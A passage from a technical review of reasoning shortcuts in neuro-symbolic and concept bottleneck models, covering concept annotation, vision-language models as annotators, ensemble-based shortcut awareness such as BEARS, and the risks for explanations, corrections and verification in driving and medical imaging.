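Combined with the Semantic Loss, the prototype method read 85.4% of the digits correctly in the rerun, compared with 98% in its original publication. The rerun's standard deviation was 17 percentage points, which Galván-López and colleagues attribute to runs that fell into shortcuts. The two experiments used different numbers of altered copies of the annotated images, which may explain part of the gap in accuracy. One annotated image per digit makes shortcuts less likely but does not reliably prevent them.

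The researchers also removed parts of Soft-PNet one at a time on the Sudoku task. Without the random changes to the candidates, it read 98.5% of the digits correctly, almost the same as the full model. When it kept only one candidate, it read 73.0%. When it chose candidates without the prototypes, it still read 90.0% of the digits correctly, but its F1 score for judging whole boards fell from 88.5% to 32.0%.

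### Results on real driving photographs

Of these three recent methods, only Andolfi and Giunchiglia's has been tested on real driving photographs. Galván-López and colleagues list testing on BDD-OIA as future work, and Takemura and Inoue acknowledge that their findings may not extend beyond digits.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 BDD-OIA frames with all 21 concepts (2,646 yes-or-no labels), choosing the frames so that each concept was present in at least six. DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, a gain smaller than the standard deviation across runs (0.15). Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35 as the model used many more combinations of concepts, but most of its concepts were still wrong. Training an ordinary network on the same frames first gave a concept F1 of 0.05, no better than without the annotations.

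Adding frames with only action labels did not help. As the researchers added them, concept scores fell sharply for an ordinary DeepProbLog model that also had the 126 annotated frames. With more of these frames, training more strongly rewards any grounding that gets the actions right. The prototype model's concept scores stayed stable.

Several features of the data explain why the repair works much worse here. Some concepts are rare, so six positive examples may show little of their variety. The model receives single frames, but some annotations make sense only as part of a sequence. For example, in one frame marked "rider", the rider has already moved far away.

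The annotations also do not always mean what the concept names suggest. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames with pedestrians crossing the road. In the first, the annotators marked "pedestrian" because the car stops for them. In the second, the light is red, so the annotators marked the light as the reason for stopping instead of "pedestrian". A model that learned these annotations perfectly would report no pedestrian in the second frame, even though people are crossing. More annotation of this kind would teach the model why the car stops, not what is on the road.

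The network's design is another obstacle. The prototype model has 21 separate networks, one for each concept, but all of them receive the same summary of the whole scene, so the "pedestrian" network can still respond to a red light. Separate networks make annotations carry over between scenes only if each network also receives its own part of the image.

On digits, prototypes trained with the Semantic Loss and ten annotated images got 98% of the concepts right on new combinations in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiments. In the rerun, they got 85% and Soft-PNet got 96%. On real driving photographs, full annotation still gives the best result. Marconato and colleagues used it to reach a concept F1 of 60.3% in 2023, compared with 16% from 126 annotated frames in another paper, though the two papers average F1 differently.

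Developers can reduce the annotation work by labeling only the examples about which a well-calibrated model is least certain, or by using a pretrained model as the annotator, if its answers are reliable. Marconato and colleagues also point out that some shortcuts matter more than others. If the car has to stop for any obstacle, confusing two kinds of obstacle may be harmless, but confusing pedestrians with red lights becomes dangerous once the rules change. They suggest annotating the concepts in dangerous confusions first and using prototypes to get more out of those annotations.

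## Can pretrained vision-language models supply reliable concepts?

The repairs that worked on digits still needed a person to annotate a few images, and on street photographs no method has done better than annotating every image. Many developers now use a *vision-language model* for this work, which is a network already trained on a very large collection of captioned images. Because the model links pictures to words, a developer can describe a concept in plain language, such as "red wing", and get annotations without a human annotator.

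### How a pretrained model supplies concepts

CLIP, the most common choice, converts images and texts into lists of numbers, and the lists for a picture and a fitting caption are similar. The similarity between a photograph and the phrase "red wing" is the concept's score. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to build a bottleneck model from such scores. Label-free CBMs train a new concept extractor to reproduce the scores. LaBo feeds them directly into the layer that computes the label. VLG-CBM replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around the objects that match a description. A developer can also ask a model that answers in text, such as LLaVA, a yes-or-no question about each concept.

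A language model can also write the list of concepts. Moreau and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet propose the concepts for their news classifier and used CLIP and a text model to score them. They treated these scores as the true concept labels, so the classifier's concept accuracy measures agreement with other pretrained models, not with people.

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving out the training. A large pretrained model lists the symbols in the input, such as the digits in a picture, and an ordinary program computes the answer from them.

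### Why it might work

Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to act like two of the known repairs, concept annotation and multi-task learning. A network probably has to keep elementary properties such as colour and shape apart to match captions with images across a huge collection. A network that treated pedestrians and red lights as the same thing would match many captions to the wrong images.

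Even unreliable annotations could remove a shortcut. When a network reads the two bits of an exclusive-or separately, only the intended reading and the one that swaps 0 and 1 fit the labels. Suppose a pretrained model annotates 60% of the bits correctly, with random mistakes. The intended reading then agrees with 60% of the annotations and the swapped one with 40%, so training on the annotations can favor the intended reading. This doesn't work if the mistakes are systematic, for example if the pretrained model also confuses 0 with 1.

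Stein and colleagues compared pretrained models that they only prompted, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with two systems trained for each task, Scallop and ISED. The best prompted model was 39 percentage points more accurate on questions about family relationships and 15 points more accurate on questions about rendered objects. It was 11 points less accurate at adding five handwritten digits, 25 points less accurate at handwritten arithmetic and 31 points less accurate at identifying leaves. The gaps were smaller for larger pretrained models. Prompted models also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar input. Adding 3% noise to the images of handwritten arithmetic lowered the trained system's accuracy by 21 points and the prompted one's by 6.

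### Agreement with human annotations

Debole and colleagues checked the models' annotations against human ones in three image collections: rendered objects with 42 concept values, celebrity faces with 39 concepts such as glasses or a smile, and the bird photographs with 112. They gave every model the existing list of concepts, so a badly chosen list could not explain poor results. The table gives precision, then recall.

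| Annotator | Rendered objects | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The models annotated the simplest images worst. Each rendered scene has five of the 42 concept values, so marking values at random would give a precision of about 12%, roughly the same as LLaVA's. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images look too different from the models' training images, and doubt that the models have trouble with colours and shapes as such.

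Grounding DINO's bird scores look too good. The 112 concepts usually come with species-wide labels, which agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so an annotator that relied on the photograph alone should not match the species-wide labels almost perfectly. One possible explanation is that the prompts for each photograph named only the concepts of its own species, which would reveal most of the answers.

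### Good labels from poor concepts

In 2025, Debole and colleagues found that models with machine-annotated concepts often matched the label scores of a model with human annotations, although their concepts were much worse. The 2025 concept scores are hard to interpret. The label-free model had a concept ROC-AUC of 0.31 on the rendered objects, where guessing scores 0.5. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, reported 0.72 for the same method on the same data. The table gives the 2026 figures, with label F1 followed by concept ROC-AUC.

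| Source of the concepts | Rendered objects | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, every training image | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.69, 0.97 |
| LaBo (CLIP) | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.98, 0.66 | 0.27, 0.66 |
| Label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.96, 0.72 | 0.99, 0.68 | 0.67, 0.45 |
| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.98, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.91 |

On the faces, where the label was the person's gender, all three machine-annotated models predicted the label better than the model with human annotations, but their concepts were far worse. On the birds, the label-free model identified species almost as well as the human-annotated one, although its concepts were slightly worse than guesses. LaBo had better bird concepts than the label-free model but was much worse at identifying species. Debole and colleagues attribute this low score to LaBo being the only model that didn't use a network pretrained on these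 birds. If so, the other models' accuracy on species came mostly from that network and not from the concepts.

This fits Tapli and colleagues' finding that bottleneck models with two linear layers work about as well when their "concepts" are random strings. They fix this by adding a nonlinear step to the concept extractor, so that the two layers are no longer equivalent to a single linear layer. This makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts, but it doesn't correct wrong annotations.

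Debole and colleagues also measured leakage in 2025, meaning the extra information that predicted concepts carry about the label beyond the true concept values. They ranked the concepts by how strongly the true values relate to the label, starting with the weakest, and compared a classifier that used the first few predicted concepts with one that used the true values of the same concepts. Leakage is higher when the predicted concepts do better. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on the faces was 0.41 with human annotations, 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 for the model with LLaVA's annotations. On the birds it was at most 0.02 for the machine-annotated models and 0.10 for the human-annotated one, so machine annotation does not always increase leakage.

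### Puzzles made of simple shapes

Vision-language models also make mistakes on concepts that seem trivial to people. In *Bongard in Wonderland* (2024), Wüst, Woydt and colleagues tested them on 100 Bongard problems, puzzles from 1970. Each puzzle has six black-and-white diagrams on the left that share a property, such as containing a triangle, and six on the right that share a contrasting one. The solver has to state both. OpenAI's o1, the best of eight models from 2024 and early 2025, solved 43 puzzles, while the best of 20 human participants solved 68.

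The test more relevant to annotation gave the models both properties and asked which one applied to each diagram. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified all 12 diagrams correctly in only 30 of the 100 puzzles. This scoring is strict, since a model that judged 92% of the diagrams correctly, with independent mistakes, would reach about the same result. But some mistakes were clearly systematic. When the models had to tell clockwise from counter-clockwise spirals, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "clockwise" almost every time.

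The models also often stated a puzzle's rule correctly and then misclassified its diagrams. o1 solved 44 puzzles in at least two of three attempts, but it passed the other tests on only 14 of them. As with a reasoning shortcut, a correct answer did not show that the model had recognised the concept in each image.

### Symbol hallucination

Stein and colleagues examined the problems that the trained system, Scallop, got right and the prompted Gemini got wrong, to see whether Scallop had read the input more accurately. Scallop had identified the true symbols in none of these cases for the family relationships, 14% for the rendered objects and 16% for the leaves. They use the term *symbol hallucination* for cases where the network outputs symbols that are not in the input but lead the program to the right answer. The percentages cover only problems where Gemini failed, so they do not show how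 often Scallop's symbols are wrong in general.

For the leaves, the program is a decision tree over the edge, shape and texture, taken from a plant database. The researchers asked people online to check Scallop's symbols. About 59% of the answers rejected its description of the edge, and 60% rejected its description of the shape. People agreed about texture barely more often than they would by chance, so the photographs probably don't show it clearly enough to check.

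Symbol hallucination includes reasoning shortcuts, but also cases where the program is flawed. In a reasoning shortcut, the rules are correct and the true concepts would give the right label too. In one of the family puzzles, Gemini extracted the right facts, but the program's rules were too limited to derive an answer from them. Scallop produced a false fact, that Benjamin is the son of Timothy, and reached the right answer. Annotating the concepts would remove a shortcut, but here it would make the answers worse unless someone also repaired the program.

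A prompted model has not trained on the task's labels, so nothing pushes it towards mistakes that keep the label right. When it misreads a symbol that matters, the program will often return a wrong answer, which a user can notice. This protection may be weaker if the model also writes the program, because it can then produce symbols and rules that fit each other but not the picture. Marconato and colleagues describe symbol hallucination as a failure of models prompted to produce both. But Stein and colleagues measured it in trained networks with programs that people had supplied, so their figures are not evidence about generated programs.

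A related weakness arises earlier, when a model chooses the symbols. In *Concept-RuleNet*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue that current methods derive symbols only from label names, so the symbols are weakly tied to the images. Their system instead generates its concepts from a sample of the training images.

### How well do the models of 2026 see?

CLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4o are old by now, and newer models recognise basic concepts much better. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested eight models on 2,876 short questions about images. It included only questions that three people had answered correctly. The table shows the share of questions that two generations of OpenAI's models answered correctly.

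| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Perceiving colour | 37.2% | 65.4% |
| Recognising characters | 19.6% | 53.9% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |

These error rates don't represent everyday use, because Su and colleagues removed questions that the models found too easy, which lowers the scores, and counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right, which raises them. A question such as "Is there a traffic light?" would probably be easier than most of the remaining ones.

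A speech bubble in one image contains the misspelled word "cirto", and GPT-6 Astra and three other models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt. This kind of mistake would matter a great deal for annotation, because an annotator that reports what is usual instead of what is visible would repeat the mistake in the species-wide bird annotations.

Other tests from 2026 give very different results, depending on the task:

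- In January, *KidVis* (2026) gave GPT-5 a score of 67.3 on basic visual abilities, against 95.3 for people.
- In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported 10.6% for GPT-5.5, 3.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 96.1% for people, on tasks such as counting the connected parts of a figure.
- In August, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested Gestalt grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as belonging together. Seven of the eight Claude models listed scored above the human average of 71.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 82.5%.

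Concept lists include colours and shapes far more often than exact counts, so the improvement in recognising colour and shape helps with annotation. But labelling 25,000 faces with 39 concepts takes almost a million yes-or-no answers, and Debole and colleagues say that developers rarely use larger models for this because of the computation required.

### Concepts that take expertise

Better recognition of everyday things may not carry over to medicine. Su and colleagues discarded any question that required specialised knowledge, so their scores don't show whether GPT-6 Astra can recognise streaks in a melanoma.

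A May 2026 study by Debole and colleagues included a medical test on about 10,000 images of skin lesions. The concepts were seven types of lesion, and the label was benign or malignant. The three machine-annotated models had concept ROC-AUCs between 0.50 and 0.57, little or no better than guessing. A model trained on expert annotations for every training image reached 0.91.

The researchers then trained with expert labels for only 340 of the roughly 7,000 training images, although the data set had labels for all of them. For each concept, they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the concept's value in a new image from annotated images with similar embeddings. This raised the ROC-AUC to 0.88 with CLIP's embeddings and to 0.92 with those of DINO, a network pretrained on images without text. An ordinary bottleneck model trained on the same number of annotated images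 reached 0.80.

CLIP's embeddings therefore contained much of the information needed to tell the lesions apart, but matching them to the lesions' names did not recover it. Pretraining cut the number of expert-annotated images the model needed by about 95%, but the model still needed the experts' annotations to link images to the right names.

However, the seven concepts were diagnoses rather than visual signs that a clinician could check in the image, such as dots or streaks. The test also used CLIP and Grounding DINO as annotators, so it does not show how well a model of GPT-6 Astra's generation would annotate the same lesions.

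## Can a model say which of its concepts not to trust?

For the skin lesions, developers still needed a few hundred expert labels to get reliable concepts out of a pretrained model, and many projects can't afford even that. In 2024, Marconato and colleagues proposed a less ambitious goal, which they called *shortcut awareness*. It accepts that some concepts will stay ambiguous and trains the model to have low confidence in those and high confidence in the rest. For example, a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights should have low confidence in both and high confidence in green lights. The proposal also requires the model's predicted labels to stay accurate and the method to work without expensive concept annotations.

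### How this differs from ordinary confidence

Many models already attach a confidence to each concept, but it usually measures how clear the input is, not whether the model has learned the right concept. In probabilistic concept bottleneck models, which Eunji Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, each concept has a probability distribution instead of a single score. According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), uncertainty in these models rises when something hides the relevant part of the image, and accuracy is lower where uncertainty is high. This helps when fog hides a pedestrian, but not when the car reads a pedestrian in clear daylight as a red light, because that ambiguity comes from training labels that fit both readings equally well.

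Two papers divide uncertainty into parts. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) gives each concept several predictors. Disagreement between the predictors measures the uncertainty that more data could reduce, and a separate output learns to match how often human annotators disagree about the image. A developer can then automate the cases where both uncertainties are low, collect data where the predictors disagree, and send ambiguous images to a person. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one of its uncertainty estimates on the model's concept errors. This requires ground-truth concepts, which developers don't have in most cases where reasoning shortcuts arise.

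### Confident in the wrong concepts

A model is well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual measure of the gap is the *expected calibration error*. It sorts n predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence:

calibration error = Σ_ℓ (|B_ℓ| / n) · |accuracy(B_ℓ) − confidence(B_ℓ)|

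If a model is 90% sure of 100 concepts and gets 60 of them right, the error is 0.30.

Marconato and colleagues measured calibration on the task with the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks got 98% or 99% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits, roughly what either of the task's two shortcuts would give. Their calibration error was about 0.70 on the digits but only 0.01 or 0.02 on the sums, so a user who looked only at the models' confidence in the sums would have had no warning that the digits were often wrong. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez make the same point about bottleneck models, which can be well calibrated on labels and still detect the wrong concepts.

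DeepProbLog got 6% of sums of new digit pairs right, with a calibration error of 0.92, so its confidence was close to 1 even though its answers were nearly always wrong. It had a label F1 of 0.72, a concept F1 of 0.34 and a concept calibration error of 0.84 on the driving photographs of BDD-OIA.

The digit figures are useful for comparing methods, but their absolute size is puzzling. A model that is completely certain and right 43% of the time has a calibration error of 0.57 under the formula above, so overconfidence alone cannot produce 0.70. The score may have been computed slightly differently.

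### An ensemble that disagrees on purpose

The researchers' own method, BEARS, trains several concept extractors and averages their concept predictions. The digit task shows why this can work. Three readings of the digits fit all four sums, and they agree on 0 and 1:

| Image shows | Intended reading | First shortcut | Second shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

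Suppose an ensemble has one member for each reading. For a 2 next to a 3, the members read 2 + 3, 3 + 2 and 4 + 1, so the ensemble gives the sum 5 with certainty but each reading of the digits a probability of one third. For a 3 next to a 4, a pair that never occurs in training, the members answer 7, 5 and 3, so the uncertainty about the digits now appears in the label, where a user can see it. All the members read an image of a 1 correctly, but the answer "1" is still not fully reliable, because one member also reads a 3 as a 1.

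Training several networks from different starting points does not guarantee that they learn different readings. BEARS therefore trains its members one after another and rewards each new one for disagreeing with the rest. Member t maximises

log p_t(y | x; K) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(C | x) ‖ p̄(C | x)) + γ₂ · H(p_t(C | x))

Here p̄ is the average of the concept predictions of members 1 to t. The first term rewards correct labels, as in DeepProbLog. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero if the new member predicts the same concepts as the average. The entropy term H rewards the new member for uncertain predictions. γ₁ and γ₂ weight the last two terms.

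Marconato and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble can be as uncertain as the task allows, but it may need as many members as there are mappings that fit the labels. For the car with three concepts, that could mean 186,624 members. In practice, a few members are enough if their predictions for the ambiguous concepts differ, and even two can help.

The table shows the concept calibration error of DeepProbLog alone and with five methods for reducing overconfidence. The driving column averages the error over the 21 concepts.

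| Method | Digits, pairs seen in training | Digits, new pairs | Driving photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Dropout (switching off random neurons) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Laplace approximation (varying the trained weights) | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

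Dropout and the Laplace approximation produce small variations of one trained network, and these probably all share its shortcut. The ordinary ensemble trains several networks but does not push them to disagree about concepts, and it did little better. BEARS roughly halved the error on the digits, and the results for the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks were similar. On the photographs it was the best method, but its average error of 0.58 is still far from good calibration.

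BEARS hardly changed label accuracy, which was 99% on the digits and fell from an F1 of 0.72 to 0.70 on the photographs. The share of digits read correctly was 43% with and without BEARS.

### What the ensemble costs

Marconato and colleagues write that 5 to 10 members are enough. They used 5 on the digit and pattern tasks, but 20 on the photographs, which have many more shortcuts. Training time grows with the number of members, and each member takes longer to train than an ordinary model because training compares its concepts with those of the earlier members. On the digits, one training step took 0.073 seconds for the fifth member and 0.011 seconds for plain DeepProbLog.

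The settings γ₁ and γ₂ also need careful tuning. If they are too small, the members learn the same shortcut, and if they are too large, the members differ but some predict the wrong labels.

### Choosing what to annotate

A model that is unsure about the concepts it tends to get wrong can also save annotation work, since people can label the most uncertain examples first. Marconato and colleagues tried this on a pattern task with coloured shapes. They gave DeepProbLog ten annotated red squares, then repeatedly requested labels for the shape and colour of the ten objects whose concepts had the highest entropy. With BEARS, more than 90% of the concepts were right once they had requested labels for about 50 objects. With plain DeepProbLog, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, the same as for objects picked at random, because entropy can't show where a model is wrong if the model is certain of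 everything.

This saving is relative to choosing examples at random. On a similar pattern task, Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes reached a concept F1 of 0.94 with one annotated image per concept value. When concepts are as easy to tell apart as squares and circles, a few well-chosen examples may therefore help more than searching for the most uncertain ones. Guided annotation probably matters more on street scenes, but the researchers did not test it there.

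### Why independent concepts block awareness

BEARS needs several networks because a single standard network, which predicts each concept independently, cannot represent the right kind of uncertainty. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the exclusive-or of two handwritten bits, where the only shortcut swaps 0 and 1.

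If the images show a 1 and a 0, an aware model should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each, which makes each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a model that treats the bits as independent multiplies the bits' probabilities and gives 0.25 to each of the four pairs, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which break the rule. The correct label then has a probability of only 0.5. To get the label right, the model has to commit to one of the two readings. In 20 training runs, every model learned to predict the label, and 11 learned the swapped digits, about as many as we would expect by chance.

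For a given true concept vector, the *confusion set* contains every concept vector that some possible grounding assigns to it. Van Krieken and colleagues prove the general result that an independent model can spread its probability over the whole set only if some concepts have the same value throughout the set and the others appear in every combination. This is because an independent model that is unsure about two concepts gives some probability to all four combinations of them, so all four must lead to the right label.

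In the car example, a model that treats concepts as independent can be certain there is a pedestrian and uncertain whether there is also a red light, since the car must stop either way. It cannot be uncertain which of the two is present, because it would then give some probability to neither being present. Standard DeepProbLog therefore cannot be uncertain about both pedestrians and red lights while being certain about green lights.

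The exceptions are concepts whose values don't affect the labels. Van Krieken and colleagues regard rules with such concepts as meaningless in practice, but the full driving rules contain one. The value of "follow" never changes the permitted actions, so an independent model could at least represent uncertainty about that concept. The condition is even stricter for a model that has to represent every possible weighting of the readings, because each confusion set may then contain at most two vectors, which must differ in a single concept.

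BEARS avoids the limit by averaging several models. Each model treats the concepts as independent, but their average can still represent dependence between concepts. If one model is certain of "pedestrian only" and another of "red light only", their average gives each a probability of 0.5 and gives "neither" zero.

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) keeps the concept predictions independent but adds to the training objective a preference for some combinations of concepts. This may steer a model towards the intended reading, but if the theorem applies, the trained model still can't represent uncertainty among the readings that remain.

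### Is independence really the problem?

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, argue that the independence assumption helps. In their experiments, it prevented a "winner-take-all" effect, in which a model puts all its probability on whichever valid combination it happens to favour early in training. They also trace earlier criticism of the assumption to a non-standard version of the Semantic Loss that leaves out negative examples.

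van Krieken and colleagues reply that the test task in that paper has no shortcuts. Its label is 0 only if both images show a 1. A network that reads each digit separately can learn from these examples what a 1 looks like, and then learn from mixed pairs what a 0 looks like. To compare the two situations, they trained three kinds of model on this task and on the exclusive-or. One kind predicts the digits independently. The joint model looks at both images together and chooses among the four pairs. The sequential model predicts one digit and then the other, given the first. The table gives percentages, with concept accuracy followed by concept calibration error.

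| Model | Training | Task without shortcuts | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Semantic Loss | 99.9, 0.2 | 45.0, 55.0 |
| Joint | Semantic Loss | 69.3, 29.7 | 53.6, 45.0 |
| Joint | Equal probabilities | 75.7, 0.8 | 45.6, 6.6 |
| Sequential | Semantic Loss | 99.9, 0.1 | 45.0, 55.0 |
| Sequential | Equal probabilities | 88.8, 15.0 | 51.0, 10.2 |

"Equal probabilities" means training the model to give the same probability to every pair that fits the label. This makes the joint and sequential models aware on the exclusive-or. They still get about half the digits right, but their confidence is now also close to half. With the Semantic Loss, the same networks settle on one reading, much as the independent model does, so a more flexible network is not enough to make a model aware.

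Neither side's preferred setup works well on both tasks. The sequential model is excellent on the first task with one kind of training and shortcut-aware on the second with the other. The equal-probability target is too cautious where the data determine the concepts. In the task without shortcuts, a label of 1 fits three pairs, and the target trains the model to split its probability among all three even though other examples show which is right. Independence helps when the labels identify the concepts but hinders otherwise, and a developer often can't tell in advance which case applies.

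### Predicting concepts step by step

*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* lists three ways to make a model aware of reasoning shortcuts: ensembles such as BEARS, an equal-probability target, and a network that models the concepts jointly. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) take the third approach using diffusion, a technique from image and text generation. The model starts with all the concepts hidden and reveals them gradually. At each step, the network predicts the hidden concepts from the image and the concepts already revealed.

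Given a 1 and a 0 in the exclusive-or task, an ideal model of this kind first gives each value of the first bit a probability of 0.5 and picks one at random. It then gives the second bit the opposite value with certainty. Each step treats the hidden concepts as independent, so the model can reuse the fast calculations of ordinary neuro-symbolic systems, but the sequence of steps links the concepts. To predict a label, the model generates many concept vectors, applies the rules to each and takes the most common answer.

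The true concepts aren't available to hide and reveal during training, so the model trains on concept vectors that it generates itself and that fit the label. An entropy term keeps it from always generating the same vector. The simple version of this term spreads the predictions over all concept values, while the other uses the rules to spread them only over combinations that fit the label.

The table compares the two versions with DeepProbLog alone and with DeepProbLog plus BEARS. All figures are percentages. The driving scores come from a different setup from the BEARS paper's.

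| Task and measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | Diffusion, simple term | Diffusion, term with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 4: concept accuracy | 42.8 | 43.3 | 79.4 | 71.2 |
| Digits 0 to 4: calibration error | 69.4 | 36.8 | 37.9 | 4.6 |
| Digits 0 to 4, new pairs: concept accuracy | 39.0 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Digits 0 to 4, new pairs: calibration error | 86.7 | 37.9 | 32.8 | 11.2 |
| 16 digit pairs: concept accuracy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20.3 |
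| 16 digit pairs: calibration error | 81.0 | 28.8 | 20.9 | 2.6 |
| Driving: concept F1 | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 | – |
| Driving: calibration error | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 | – |

On digits, the version that uses the rules is far better calibrated than BEARS. The simple version is not consistently better than BEARS. Only the simple version has results on driving photographs, where BEARS did slightly better on both measures. The best results therefore depend on a calculation that needs the rules in a compact logical form, which is not available for every task.

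The diffusion model's higher concept accuracy does not mean that it has found the intended concepts. On the 16 digit pairs, six readings of each digit fit the sums, so picking one at random would be right 17% of the time, close to the measured 20.3%. On the digits 0 to 4, random picks among the three readings would be right about 62% of the time. The model beat that figure on the pairs it had seen, but most of its gain over DeepProbLog is what we would expect from spreading its guesses across the readings. In the task with 16 digit pairs, its most common answer for new pairs was right only 0.02% of the time.

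### What awareness leaves unrepaired

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues state that awareness does not reduce the number of shortcuts. It helps users see which concepts to distrust, which is most useful when only some are ambiguous. On the 16 digit pairs every digit is ambiguous, so a perfectly aware model would be uncertain about all of them, and the user's only option would be to stop relying on its concepts.

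Awareness is also hard to check without concept annotations, because the calibration error compares confidence with the true concepts. One substitute is to train several models to high label accuracy and see whether their concepts agree. Disagreement means that the task has shortcuts or that some of the models have not learned it fully. Even if the models agree, their concepts may still be wrong. All models with perfect labels must predict the same concepts when a task has no shortcuts, but the overview points out that the reverse does not hold.

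Training favours some shortcuts over others, such as reading a handwritten 4 as a 9, so different models can make the same mistake. If every member of an ordinary ensemble learned that shortcut, they would all agree on the wrong concept. BEARS encourages its members to differ to prevent this, but if that encouragement is too weak, they can still converge on one shortcut, and their agreement then looks like confidence in a correct concept.

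## What does this mean for driving, medicine and other high-stakes uses?

How much a wrong concept matters depends on how people use it. The car that reports every pedestrian as a red light still obeys its rule and stops whenever it should on familiar roads, which is enough for a buyer who needs nothing else. Problems begin when people read the concepts, correct them, write new rules that use them or try to prove something about them.

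### Explanations

Suppose a self-driving car stops for a pedestrian but gives a red light as its reason. A passenger who looks at the road will see that there is no red light, but someone who checks only whether the explanation fits the decision won't notice the error. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, which describes a method for diagnosing skin lesions, suggests looking at the image again when a predicted concept, such as symmetry, seems inconsistent with the diagnosis. This catches some ordinary detection errors, but it can't catch a reasoning shortcut, because the concepts in a shortcut always imply the label.

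The reader therefore has to compare each concept with the image, which only works if a person can see the concept there. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reproduces explanations from several existing models for skin lesions. One model predicted melanoma mainly because of a concept called "cancer", which only repeats the diagnosis. In another, the top concept behind a melanoma prediction was "magnesium", which nobody can see in a photograph.

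### Corrections

Suppose a car has stopped for a pedestrian on a street without traffic lights, but it reports a red light and no pedestrian. A remote operator correctly sets "red light" to "absent". With neither concept present, the rule returns "go", and the car drives at the pedestrian unless the operator also sets "pedestrian" to "present". Verghese and colleagues found that partial corrections can raise the error in models with extra unnamed neurons. In this example, a partial correction causes an error in a model that has no such neurons and whose rule is correct.

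Breast ultrasound provides measurements. Radiologists describe a lump by standard features such as its shape, margin and orientation. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, trained models to predict six such features and then whether the lump is malignant. They replaced some of the predicted features with the values that expert readers had assigned, and recorded whether the error of the final prediction rose or fell. *Harm* is the average rise, counting a fall as zero, and *gain* is the average fall, counting a rise as zero:

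error after correction = error before correction + harm − gain

The study compared training that minimises the average error over an image's possible corrections with training that minimises the worst error. The table shows how much worst-case training reduced both harm and gain when the training and test images came from the same source and both models started from the same uncorrected prediction.

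| Image source | Reduction in harm | Reduction in gain |
|---|---|---|
| Private hospital collection | 0.0081 | 0.0173 |
| BUSI647 (public) | 0.0202 | 0.0390 |
| BUS-BRA (public) | 0.0390 | 0.0731 |

Worst-case training reduced the help from corrections by roughly two units for every unit of harm it avoided. Help fell by more than harm in all 21 combinations of training and test sources, although these are not independent because they share images and models. A smaller test on 146 reserved cases found the same pattern, but that result could be chance. A hospital that asks a supplier only how much damage corrections do could therefore end up with a model that responds weakly to every correction. The net loss occurred only where the models predicted the concepts poorly.

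### Proofs about concepts

As Marconato and colleagues warn, wrong grounding also undermines tools that verify requirements such as always stopping for pedestrians.

For the car that never reports a pedestrian, the proof succeeds only because no image makes "pedestrian" true, so none can violate the requirement. A tool could equally prove that the car always accelerates when "pedestrian" is true. An engineer can guard against this by checking that at least one image makes the concept true. But a model that has swapped its two concepts would pass this check, because images of red lights make "pedestrian" true.

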